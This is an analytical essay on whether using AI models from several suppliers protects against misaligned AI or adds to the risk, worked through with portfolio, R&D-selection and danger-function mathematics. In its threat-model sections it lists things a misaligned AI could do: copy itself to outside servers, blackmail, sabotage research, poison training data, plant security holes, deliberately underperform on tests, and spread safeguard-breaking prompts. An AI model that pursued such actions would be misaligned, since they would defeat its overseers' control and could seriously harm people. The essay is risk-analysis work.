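# When several AI suppliers protect against misalignment, and when they add to the risk

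## How spreading risk works with investments and what is claimed for AI suppliers

Supplier diversification in artificial intelligence means relying on models from several developers instead of one. A bank diversifies when it runs its customer service on one developer's model and its fraud checks on another's, and a ministry does so when it keeps contracts with three developers and moves work between them. The practice has become normal among large firms. According to *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), 81% of enterprises run three or more model families, up from 68%.

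Most people who recommend using several AI suppliers are concerned about access or price. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to the newest model from Anthropic, a leading American developer. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank gave the lesson for customers: "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." *Nadella warns companies relying on one AI model may not survive* (Sunil, 2026) reports a blunt warning from Microsoft's chief executive the following month. *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) reports that in September an executive of Cohere, a rival developer that stands to benefit, cited Anthropic's troubles as a reason not to rely on one provider. Messer worries about a "choke point", where one party sets the price and decides what the customer may use.

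A second supplier is good protection against a service stopping or its price doubling, because the customer notices at once, knows which supplier is responsible and can move the work. This protection is much less secure against a misaligned system, meaning an AI system that pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developer and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system may go on working well at the usual price, so the customer may not know there is a reason to switch.

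Counting suppliers is also harder than it looks. For misalignment, a supplier is a developer that trains its own models and provides them to others, so a firm that resells another developer's model under a new name is not a separate supplier. It is often more useful to count lineages, which are families of models that descend from the same training process, because a fault that enters in training can pass to every model in the family. Even separate lineages may have a shared flaw, a cause of misalignment that affects several of them at once. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes a related problem in ordinary business use. Researchers at Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen found that apparently independent AI systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of reaching decisions, so a firm's providers can still fail together.

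The advice to use several AI suppliers gets much of its authority from investment, where few people question spreading money over many holdings. Variety can help there in two ways, by averaging and by selection, and each requires something different of the investor.

### Averaging

Suppose an investor owns one share whose yearly return has a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how far returns typically stray from their average. If the investor moves half the money into a second share with the same standard deviation and unrelated returns, the standard deviation of the combined investment falls to 14.1%. Bad years for one share often coincide with ordinary or good years for the other, so the two partly offset each other.

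The general rule covers N equal holdings, each with standard deviation σ, where every pair has the correlation ρ. Correlation measures how closely two holdings move together: 0 for no linear relation, 1 for lockstep. The variance of the whole, which is the square of its standard deviation, equals

σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ]

Part of a portfolio's variance comes from the holdings' separate swings, and this part shrinks in proportion to 1/N as holdings are added. The rest comes from the holdings moving together, and adding more of them does not remove it. As N grows, the variance approaches ρσ², so the standard deviation cannot fall below σ√ρ. For shares with a standard deviation (σ) of 20% and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, that floor is about 11%.

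| Holdings | Standard deviation, ρ = 0 | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 11.1% |

When shares are correlated, the first five holdings provide most of the reduction in risk, and the next ninety-five reduce it by only about two more points. If AI suppliers share training data and methods, their faults are probably correlated too, and using many suppliers may give little more protection than using a few.

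The investor in this example can hold both shares to the end and get the smaller swings without ever looking at the accounts or spotting the losing share. A large part of averaging's appeal is that it works without this knowledge.

Spreading risk does not change the expected loss. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) compares a spread portfolio with a "one-basket" portfolio, which puts everything on a single holding drawn at random according to the same weights. The spread portfolio's loss is exactly the average of what the random draw could produce. As long as expected losses are finite, the two portfolios therefore lose the same amount on average, and the spread one varies less. Anyone averse to risk will prefer the spread portfolio, but someone who minds only the expected loss has no reason to. If the harm from faulty AI systems simply adds up, then dividing a fixed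 amount of work among equally doubtful suppliers makes very bad outcomes rarer without reducing the expected harm.

The economist Paul Samuelson argued in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that an insurer reduces its total risk by subdividing it, and that people are mistaken when they say it does so by insuring more ships. If an insurer takes on a hundred independent ships in full, the standard deviation of its total loss is ten times that of one ship. If it takes a hundredth part of each ship instead, the standard deviation is one tenth that of one ship.

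Both situations occur with AI. A ministry that splits its paperwork among four suppliers is like an insurer that takes a quarter of the risk on each of four ships. A country in which four developers each deploy a system that could do the whole damage alone is like an insurer that covers all four ships in full, so the formula for the average does not show that the country is safer.

### Selection

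Variety can also help because someone can try several options and drop those that turn out to be bad. The classic treatment is by Richard Nelson, an economist who worked on the problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. His *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) suggested that the most efficient way to develop a weapon might be to run parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages. A 1961 paper presented the argument to a wider audience with a worked example, which *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out.

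The Air Force wants a new fighter and does not know which design is best. Building and test-flying a prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. If at least one prototype is good, the Air Force finishes a good one and drops the rest. Otherwise, it has to finish a poor one.

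With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100), or $90 million. With two, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64%, and the expected cost comes to 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100), or $88 million. The second prototype more than pays for itself. It also brings the expected completion date forward by seven months. Nelson then put a price of $1 million on each month of delay, which makes three prototypes the best choice:

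| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| 2 | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| 3 | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |

All of the gain comes from the test. If the Air Force had to choose between the two finished prototypes by tossing a coin, without the test result, the chance of ending up with a good design would fall back to 40%. The programme would cost $100 million and take 58 months, and the second prototype would have added $10 million to the bill without any benefit.

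A test that sometimes errs falls in between. If it classifies each design correctly with probability r, two prototypes lead to a good design with probability 0.16 + 0.48r. The 0.16 is the chance that both designs are good, so that either choice works, and the 0.48 is the chance that only one is, so that the result depends on the test. On Nelson's figures, the second prototype saves money only if the test is right at least about 92% of the time, or about 76% if the cost of delay is counted. A fairly accurate test can therefore fail to justify a second option.

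The saying that diversification works only if the losers can be dropped is true of selection but not of averaging. An investor who holds two shares can reduce risk by averaging their returns, without dropping either. When the Air Force orders two prototypes, it is selecting, and it gains only because it drops one.

Large projects have worked this way. According to Scherer, the American atomic bomb programme began with five methods of producing fissionable material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifugal separation was among the favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and the programme cancelled plans for a production plant in November 1942. A programme that had committed to a single method in December 1941 could easily have chosen the centrifuge.

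Scherer also points out that Nelson's comparison leaves out the option of trying designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype and begin the next only if the last one proves poor. With up to three attempts, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than any parallel programme, while the expected time rises to 65.7 months. So a buyer can choose among designs without developing them all at once, though developing them together is faster. The nearest equivalent among AI suppliers is a spare supplier, which a customer keeps ready but does not use until another has to be dropped.

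For AI, the test flight corresponds to identification, which means finding out which system is misaligned before the harm is done. Grounding the bad prototype corresponds to withdrawal, which means ending the use of a system everywhere it could do that harm. Nelson could take both for granted, because a poor fighter design can't deceive its testers, and an aircraft that has flown only at a test field is easy to ground. His test also establishes that the chosen design is good. The AI equivalent would be verification, which means showing that a system's goals are the intended ones, a much stronger result than failing to find a fault.

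The timing also differs. Nelson recommended variety at the stage when mistakes are cheap, and a poor prototype in his example wastes $10 million but hurts nobody. Customers with several AI suppliers are usually already using all of them for real work. Testing a system that way is worthwhile only if the worst it can do during the trial is small.

### Where averaging fails

Averaging requires less of its user than selection does, but it works only for losses that adding more holdings can smooth out, which is not true of all losses.

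Very large losses are sometimes much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Statisticians describe such losses with a tail index, α. The chance of a loss greater than x falls roughly as x to the power −α. If α is 2, doubling x cuts that chance to about a quarter. If α is 0.5, doubling x cuts it only to about 70%. When α is 1 or less, the losses have no finite average, so the average of the recorded losses tends to keep rising as new, much larger losses occur.

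Rustam Ibragimov, an econometrician, showed in work from 2004 onwards that spreading makes matters worse for a wide class of such losses. The usual yardstick here is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small probability, say 1%. A property of stable distributions, a family of curves that includes the bell curve, gives the size of the effect. Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, state it in general form. For N equal and independent holdings centred on zero, it means that the average behaves like a single holding multiplied by

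N^(1/α − 1)

For the bell curve, α is 2 and the multiplier is one over the square root of N, the rule that took 20% down to 14.1%. At α = 1, spreading leaves the value at risk unchanged. At α = 0.5, the multiplier is N itself, so two holdings double the value at risk and ten multiply it by ten. *Risk Concentration and Diversification* (2009) gives the same expression as an approximation for very rare losses under other distributions with tails of this kind.

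When a holding is split into two halves, a disaster in one half has to be twice as large to do the same damage. At α = 0.5, a disaster twice as large is still about 70% as likely, and it can now happen in either half, so the chance of serious damage rises by about 40%.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of the tail index between 0.6 and 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyber losses, and below 1 for casualties in major earthquakes and pandemics. At 0.7, splitting an investment between two holdings raises the value at risk by about a third. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the tail index for misaligned systems. Cyber losses are perhaps the closest comparison with a track record, and their tail index is in the range where spreading risk increases it.

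One objection is that real losses are always finite, because there is only so much money and only so many people. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) derives the same reversal but cautions that such catastrophic models may not be practically relevant. Chen and Wang reply that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, whatever the upper limit on losses.

Ibragimov and Walden showed that spreading can still raise the value at risk when losses have a ceiling, provided the ceiling is high enough. In their example, with α at 0.85 and a 1% value at risk, the worst possible loss has to be nearly 2,700 times the value at risk before they can guarantee that one holding is safer than two by this measure. For twenty holdings the figure is about 15,000. They warn that these are cautious bounds and that the true thresholds may be considerably lower. Still, the figures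 are large enough to make the heavy-tail argument a poor general objection to using several suppliers.

In their analysis, when losses have a ceiling, the spread portfolio is always safer again somewhere among the very worst outcomes. Someone who minds each extra unit of loss more than the one before will therefore still choose to spread. People who don't care about losses beyond a certain point can prefer not to spread. The owners of a limited company, for example, cannot lose more than their stake. Catastrophe may put everyone in a similar position. If any loss above some level means the end of a society, its members don't benefit from a portfolio that makes losses above that level smaller. They care only about the chance of exceeding it.

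Whether spreading risk helps therefore depends on the loss threshold. Vincent proves that spreading independent risks always raises the chance of exceeding small thresholds, even for ordinary losses. For example, suppose each basket has an independent 10% chance of falling. Splitting eggs between two baskets instead of using one lowers the chance of losing all of them from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance of losing any from 10% to 19%. Most people accept that exchange because half the eggs are still useful.

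Some AI systems may be capable of a decisive failure, in which a single misaligned system is enough to cause the catastrophe, whatever the others do. The threshold is then one failure instead of half, so the relevant figure is the 19% chance of at least one failure. The other systems cannot offset the loss because it is already total. In this case, adding suppliers without any means of telling them apart adds ways for the catastrophe to happen.

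In many uses of AI, harm adds up from many small errors. If a model mishandles refund requests, for example, giving half of them to a supplier whose model has different faults makes a very bad year less likely, even if nobody finds out which model is worse. Using several suppliers then works like owning a range of shares, which protects an investor who never looks at them. The hard cases are systems that could do irreparable damage alone. For those, several suppliers can help only in the way that several prototypes helped the Air Force, which requires someone to find the bad one and stop using it in time.

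## Working out whether one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe

Suppose a government uses AI systems from several suppliers, can't tell which are misaligned, and couldn't stop using one in time even if it could. Whether the extra suppliers make it safer depends on how many of the systems have to be misaligned to cause a catastrophe. Each new supplier increases the risk if one misaligned system is enough, and reduces it if all of them have to be misaligned.

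Let p be the chance that a lineage is misaligned, and N the number of suppliers in use, each with its own lineage. Nobody knows p for advanced systems, so we will use 10% as a round figure. Assume for now that lineages become misaligned independently, and that misaligned systems cause the catastrophe whenever there are enough of them. The second assumption is pessimistic, because a misaligned system might never get a good opportunity, or might try and fail.

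### Three cases without identification or withdrawal

Some harms need only one misaligned system. If a system with access to laboratory equipment releases a pathogen, the other suppliers' systems cannot call it back, however well they work. The country escapes only if every lineage is sound, which has probability (1 − p)^N, so the risk is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Other harms happen only if every system is misaligned. If a dam opens its gates only when the systems of all N suppliers approve, a single aligned system can block a disastrous command, so the risk is p^N.

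Harm can also grow in proportion to the share of the work done by misaligned systems. Suppose N suppliers each process an equal part of a country's benefit claims, and a misaligned system mishandles its part. If each system has probability p of being misaligned, the expected fraction of claims mishandled is p, however many suppliers there are. Adding suppliers only narrows the range of likely outcomes.

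| Suppliers | Risk if one is enough | Risk if all must be misaligned | Proportional harm: expected share | Proportional harm: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 10% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 0.001% | 10% | 13.4% |

Going from one supplier to five makes the catastrophe four times as likely if one misaligned system is enough, and ten thousand times less likely if all five must be misaligned. So misjudging which case applies matters far more than misestimating p by a few points.

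Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, a guide to arguing that an AI deployment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, give the same formula for parts of a deployment that could each do the damage alone, and call it naive. One reason is that developers may notice failed attempts and react. Under a strict policy, the developer takes all its systems out of use after the first clear attempt, and a catastrophe happens only if some attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If attempts are independent, the chance of that is

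P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)]

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and an 18% chance of being caught, the chance that one succeeds before any is caught is 10%, no matter how many systems are trying. Clymer and colleagues add that attempts are not independent, since an AI system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls. This limit on the risk depends entirely on people noticing an attempt and acting on it, which the three cases assume does not happen.

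### Danger as a function of the misaligned share

Many real harms probably fall between these cases, which *The Case for Mixed Deployment* (Cleo Nardo, 2025) connects with a single curve. Nardo asks whether a developer that trusts none of its models should run many copies of the one it trusts most, or a mixture. Copies of one model are not independent draws. Nardo quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who contrasts a large company, where perhaps one employee in a hundred is a spy, with the copies of a single model, which are probably either all working against the company or all loyal.

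The danger function F(s) gives the chance of catastrophe when a share s of the AI systems in use is misaligned. Nardo's simple version is

F(s) = s^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how the danger grows with the misaligned share. At η = 1 the danger is proportional to the share. When η is below 1, the first few misaligned systems add most of the danger, and as η approaches 0 the curve approaches the case where one is enough. When η is above 1, most of the danger comes only once nearly everything is misaligned, and a very large η approximates the case where every system must be misaligned.

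With two independent suppliers that each do half the work, there is a 1% chance that both are misaligned and an 18% chance that exactly one is. The risk of catastrophe is therefore 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.5^η. The same method gives the figures for more suppliers.

| Suppliers | Risk at η = 2 | Risk at η = 1 | Risk at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 10% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 10% | 16.3% |
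| 5 | 2.8% | 10% | 20.0% |

The pattern holds for any p. With one supplier, s is either 0 or 1, so F(s) equals s and the risk is p. With several suppliers, s can also fall between 0 and 1, where s^η is smaller than s if η is above 1 and larger than s if η is below 1. The average value of s is still p, so having several suppliers lowers the risk if η is above 1 and raises it if η is below 1.

Where η is above 1, a second supplier lowers the risk even if nobody learns which system is misaligned. This is the main exception to the claim that several suppliers protect against misalignment only if someone can find the misaligned one and drop it. For example, if three suppliers' systems vote on each decision and the majority wins, a harmful decision needs two misaligned systems, and the risk falls from 10% to 2.8%.

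Nardo thinks that η is usually above 1, meaning that one good system is more likely to be enough for safety than one bad system is to be enough for catastrophe. This is mostly because an honest system could help its users by reporting a conspiracy, pointing out a hidden weakness in code that another system wrote, or showing its full abilities in a test on which the others deliberately do badly. But nearly all of these help by revealing what the misaligned systems are doing. They give little reason to expect η above 1 where nobody can identify misaligned behaviour, so the exception is narrower in practice than in the algebra.

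Harms that require many systems at once are a better reason to use several suppliers. Clymer and colleagues give several examples. AI systems that run hospitals, power grids and food supply might jointly threaten to stop working. Many systems might attack at the same moment, before developers can tighten controls, or pool what they know to develop a weapon that none could develop alone. Even for these harms, the number of suppliers is a poor guide to safety, because a popular model runs as many copies. If one supplier's model runs half of a country's hospitals, its copies could all stop working at once without help from any other model.

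According to Nardo, a misaligned minority could act alone to copy itself to outside servers, leak secrets, blackmail someone, corrupt the training data for later models, or plant security holes. For research sabotage, Nardo suggests that corrupting 5% of the work might be enough.

A reader replied to Nardo with an example about a system that copies itself to outside servers. Suppose a misaligned system that did all of a developer's AI work would succeed in copying itself out 30% of the time. A developer with a 50% chance of having given all its work to such a system runs a 15% risk. Splitting the work evenly between a sound system and a misaligned one is safer only if the risk is then below 15%. Halving the misaligned system's share must therefore cut the danger by more than half, which means η must be above 1.

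For escapes of this kind, the reader expected that spreading the work, and so halving the misaligned system's opportunities, would make little difference by itself. If the success rate fell only from 30% to 27%, η would be about 0.15, close to the case where one misaligned system is enough. Any large gain would have to come from using the sound system to watch the other, and the reader was unsure whether that would halve the risk.

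### Whether one good system can save the rest

The same disagreement arises in debates about how many organisations should build the most advanced AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compared a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly whatever people can) with several competing ones. Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance, replied that the comparison left out an important argument against several projects.

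Scher compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, and so a higher chance that someone draws a misaligned one. They also mean more aligned systems, which could defend against the misaligned ones, so Scher's argument depends on his assumption that attack is easier than defence. If one side tried to destroy humanity and an equally well-resourced side tried to protect it, he expects that the destroyers would win.

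He gave several reasons. People die easily and fear for their families, so a system might gain control by extorting a fairly small number of them. Assassins have killed about 8% of US presidents in office. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons seemed to him to favour the attacker. He also thought an aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one would not help much. He granted that killing everyone with present technology is hard and that some defences would work, but he thought most of those defences amount to central control of AI development.

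Scher applied the same arithmetic to theft. If spies have a 50% chance of stealing the models of one central project, they would have to divide their effort among three smaller projects and might have only a 33% chance against each. The chance that at least one theft succeeds would then be about 70%.

Davidson replied that a single good project might save the rest. One responsible developer could find a reliable alignment method and share it, produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads to systems that seek power, or show that careful development can be profitable. Its aligned AI could help show whether other systems are aligned. He would rather have five projects of which two have solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

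The chance of avoiding a catastrophe depends heavily on whether one aligned system is enough to prevent it or one misaligned system is enough to cause it. If five projects each have an independent 40% chance of building an aligned system, the chance of safety is 92% under the first assumption. Under the second, all five have to succeed, and the chance is 1%. With a single project, the chance is 40% under either assumption.

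For Davidson to be right, the developer of an aligned system must be able to show that it is aligned, other developers or governments must act on the evidence, and nothing irreparable can happen in the meantime. Scher especially doubted that others would act. He gave a shared method of alignment about a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, experimental evidence of the danger 30%, and commercially workable safety practices 20%. But to share a method of alignment, companies would have to give valuable secrets to their competitors. He also guessed that fewer than 500 people could check a technical proof that one family of systems is aligned. Davidson answered that often only a few people can check a safety argument, and that everyone else can rely on a regulator's judgement.

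Davidson and Scher disagree less than this suggests. Davidson expected the good project to win by a large margin at the capabilities of the time and for a few years after, but thought this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. He later said that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six. Scher didn't accept that the margin was large even at first. Much of their dispute is therefore about when η drops below 1. A customer can ask a more modest version of that question about a particular system, namely whether its current access would let it do irreparable damage before anyone else could respond.

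The essay *"Redundant" AI alignment* uses a simple model of the balance between attack and defence. Each of n AI systems has a randomly drawn capability, and a misaligned system escapes control only if its capability exceeds what the others can use against it. If the others cannot combine their capabilities, only the strongest of them matters. A catastrophe then happens exactly when the most capable system is misaligned, so adding systems doesn't reduce the risk, and it increases the risk if more capable systems are more likely to be misaligned.

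If the other systems can pool their capabilities perfectly, adding systems starts to reduce the risk. When capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the strongest of n systems exceeds the sum of all the others with probability 1/(n − 1)!. That probability is 1 for two systems, because one is always stronger, then 1/2 for three, 1/6 for four and 1/24 for five. If each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, the risk is 10% with two systems, 5% with three, 1.7% with four and 0.4% with five. On these assumptions, a customer who goes from one supplier to two does not reduce the risk.

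The essay then allows for imperfect cooperation and for an advantage to the escaping system, and gives each system an average 5% chance of being misaligned. While capabilities are still close together, the risk with ten systems is 15% or less in 95% of its simulations. When capabilities have spread far apart, a risk above 10% remains quite likely even with 200 systems. The model counts every other system as a defender, although some of those might be misaligned too. Far fewer than 200 independent lineages exist.

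### What groups of AI agents do with a bad member

Experiments on groups of AI agents give some evidence on how readily sound systems correct a misaligned one, though none involves anything close to a catastrophe. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave teams of agents 12 tasks, some as a consultancy and some as a software company. The teams met business goals better than single agents but followed their ethical rules less closely. Transcripts suggest this was because agents with a narrow part of the job lost sight of the overall rules, and because aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones. So the sound system that the p^N formula relies on to block the harm may well not do so unless someone has given it that job and the power to carry it out.

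In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) put one misaligned agent into four-player teams in a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked and ran 720 episodes. Having three aligned members did not guarantee that a team would hold up. How well it did depended less on detection alone than on whether one chat message named both the misaligned agent and what it was doing wrong.

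The shape of the danger function can also depend on what counts as harm. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports experiments in which up to 10% of a group's agents stubbornly held one opinion. The group's average opinion hardly moved, so if the harm is a misaligned minority winning over the others, a tenth of the agents cause almost none of it. But the stubborn agents often kept the group from agreeing at all. The share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7% for one small model, and from 100% to zero for Llama. If the group must agree before it can act, a misaligned tenth can do nearly all the damage.

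Some groups of agents shift suddenly at a tipping point rather than gradually. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, let 50 copies of a model choose repeatedly between two opinions, with each copy seeing what the others currently held. They then added agents that never changed their view. On one question, 35 of these stubborn agents tipped a group running on Google's Gemma 3, and it stayed tipped after the researchers removed them. On a question about renewable energy, where the model leaned more strongly one way, even 225 stubborn agents could not shift the group permanently.

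When catastrophe depends on a tipping point, adding a supplier can raise or lower the risk. Suppose a catastrophe follows once 40% of the systems in use are misaligned, suppliers have equal shares, and each supplier's lineage has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned. With one supplier, the risk is 10%. With two, it rises to 19%, because one misaligned lineage makes up half of the systems. With three, it drops to 2.8%, because one lineage is only a third of the systems and two must be misaligned. With four, it rises to 5.2%, because two misaligned lineages are still enough and there are more possible pairs. A customer who can use at most four suppliers would do best with three, and better with one than with two.

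### When the first system to arrive decides

All of these calculations assume that every system in use has a chance to do damage. If the first sufficiently powerful system determines the outcome, later ones matter much less.

The blog post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes judging a new AI system only by the risk it adds to what other developers already cause. If ten companies each add 1% of risk in a month, the total goes up by 10%. Adding the risks this way is nearly right when they are small and independent, since the exact total is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%.

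One commenter replied with a case where it fails. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of aligning it well enough that it won't. Whichever developer gets there first decides the result, because a well-aligned first system would prevent misaligned ones from arising later. The risk is the chance that anyone gets there, multiplied by the 90% chance that the first system is bad:

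0.9 × (1 − 0.2^N)

That comes to 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, and only by making it more likely that at least one developer arrives. If at least one were certain to arrive, the risk would be 90% for any number of developers. The post's author agreed that the original sum was too naive, but said it works better when the risks are small.

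The model depends on a first aligned system being able to hold back all the later ones, which is just what Scher doubts. It also takes the chance of alignment as fixed, although competition may lower it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied a race in which only the winner's precautions count and each team can go faster by taking fewer of them. Teams differ in ability, which ranges evenly from 0 to μ, and e measures how much they mind a rival winning, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as much as a disaster. If no team knows how able anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

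1 − μ/(eN)

and never less than zero. With μ and e both at 1, it is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. The extra teams do no damage themselves, since only one can win, but they push everyone to take fewer precautions.

Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams then cut precautions, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the formula gives a risk of 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

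*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between AI developers and assumes that a catastrophe at any of them hits all of them. It covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The risk of catastrophe over this period is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an input, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also works through a case that starts from 25%. The differences between these risks are therefore more informative than their absolute levels.

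In Gan's main version, a given pace of development carries the same total risk however many developers share it. The rise from 53% to 81% therefore comes entirely from faster development, with two developers taking 27.7 months over the period, three taking 18 and four taking 14.6. In another version, each developer adds its own fixed source of risk. Developers may then slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises with each one, from one to five. If the pace stayed the same as in the three-developer race, each developer alone would carry a 37% risk, and the formula for cases where one misaligned system is enough would give 60% for two developers and 84% for four.

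*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, but the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has got ahead of safety. A second firm that stays behind therefore adds no danger unless its presence makes the leader go faster.

These models concern the number of developers in a race, not the number a customer buys from. A ministry that signs a second contract with an established developer does not add a developer to the race, though its money may help keep one going. If the first system to arrive decides the outcome, the number of suppliers the ministry uses has almost no effect on the risk.

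### When one flaw affects several suppliers

Lineages are unlikely to go wrong completely independently of each other, because developers use similar methods and data. A shared flaw changes the results even if each supplier's individual risk stays the same.

Keep p at 10%, but let 5 of those 10 points come from a shared flaw that makes every lineage misaligned at once. When the shared flaw is absent, each lineage must then have a 5.3% chance of going wrong for reasons of its own, because 1 − (0.95 × 0.947) is 10%. Two suppliers are both misaligned if the shared flaw is present, or if it is absent and both go wrong separately:

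0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 5.3%

At least one is misaligned with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.947², or 14.7%.

| Outcome, with p = 10% | Independent lineages | With a 5% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of two suppliers misaligned | 19% | 14.7% |
| Both of two suppliers misaligned | 1% | 5.3% |
| Two suppliers, η = 2 | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| Two suppliers, η = 0.5 | 13.7% | 12.0% |
| Majority of three suppliers misaligned | 2.8% | 5.8% |

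When one misaligned system is enough, the shared flaw means a second supplier adds less risk, because its misalignment is more likely to coincide with the first's. When several have to be misaligned, the shared flaw removes much of the protection. A second supplier lowers the chance that all of them are misaligned to 5.3%, and adding more can never bring it below 5%. Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw nearly doubles the chance that both of two suppliers are misaligned, from 1% to 1.8%.

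Nardo gives an example with the same kind of floor. A developer has one model type with a good record and nine suspicious ones. There is a 20% chance that all ten are misaligned, a 20% chance that none is, and a 60% chance that they differ. If they differ, the type with the good record has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and each of the others has a 20% chance. At η = 5, using only the type with the good record carries a risk of 26%. The best mixture gives that type about 19% of the work and lowers the risk to about 20%. No mixture can do much better, because there is a 20% chance that all ten types are misaligned.

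A shared flaw can also arise after training. Clymer and colleagues describe prompts that break a model's safeguards and make it pass the same prompt on to other systems, like a computer virus. Using models from separate lineages can help even if nobody identifies the compromised model, as long as a prompt that works on one model fails on the rest. A second supplier whose models are vulnerable to the same prompts adds little protection.

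A shared flaw also changes what a customer should conclude after finding one misaligned system. If lineages are independent, the other supplier's system still has a 10% chance of being misaligned. With a 5% chance of a shared flaw, half of all misaligned lineages are misaligned because of that flaw, and in those cases the other supplier's system is certainly misaligned too. In the other half, it has a 5.3% chance of being misaligned for its own reasons. The overall chance is therefore 53%, so a customer who drops the first supplier and moves all its work to the second is slightly more likely than not to have moved it to another misaligned system.

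## Calculating the risk with identification and withdrawal included

The risks calculated so far assume that a misaligned system stays in use until it does its harm. Its users may find it and stop using it first. Let d be the chance that they identify a misaligned system in time, and w the chance that they then withdraw it in time. They stop a misaligned system with probability dw, so the chance that one lineage is misaligned and goes on to cause a catastrophe is

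r = p(1 − dw)

With p at 10%, d at 0.9 and w at 0.3, users stop 27% of misaligned systems and r is 7.3%. The formula keeps the pessimistic assumption that a misaligned system will do the damage if nobody stops it.

Where one misaligned system is enough and the N lineages are independent, the earlier formula applies with r in place of p:

1 − (1 − r)^N

Engineers of fault-tolerant computers use a close equivalent of dw called fault coverage. Johnson (2022), in *An Introduction to the Design and Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, defines it as the chance that a system recovers, given that a fault exists. Recovery means detecting the fault, locating it, containing it and continuing to operate. Johnson shows that if a single component is bound to fail eventually, its long-run chance of failing safely equals its coverage. The formula above gives the same result, since the chance of safety is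 dw when p is 100%. Johnson also warns that coverage is extremely hard to calculate, and that a figure such as 0.9 is meaningless unless it comes with the types of fault it covers. The same caution applies to any value of d.

### Why several suppliers are worse if d and w stay the same

Suppose d and w, and therefore r, do not depend on how many suppliers a country uses. The chance of safety with N suppliers is (1 − r)^N, so each added supplier multiplies it by 1 − r. If r is strictly between 0 and 1, the chance of safety falls with every supplier added.

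Good identification and withdrawal make the increase in risk from adding suppliers smaller but cannot reverse it. If d and w are both 0.95, the risk is 1.0% with one supplier, 1.9% with two and 4.8% with five. The number of suppliers makes no difference only if identification and withdrawal are both perfect.

In this case, identification and withdrawal are necessary for several suppliers to help, but not sufficient, because a single supplier's customers can also test its system and stop using it. To help, a second supplier has to make d or w better than it would be with only one supplier.

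When r is small, the chance that at least one of two suppliers' systems is misaligned is about 2r. To avoid adding to the overall risk, the second supplier must therefore roughly halve 1 − dw, the chance that a misaligned system is not both identified and withdrawn. With three suppliers, that chance must fall to about a third of its level with one.

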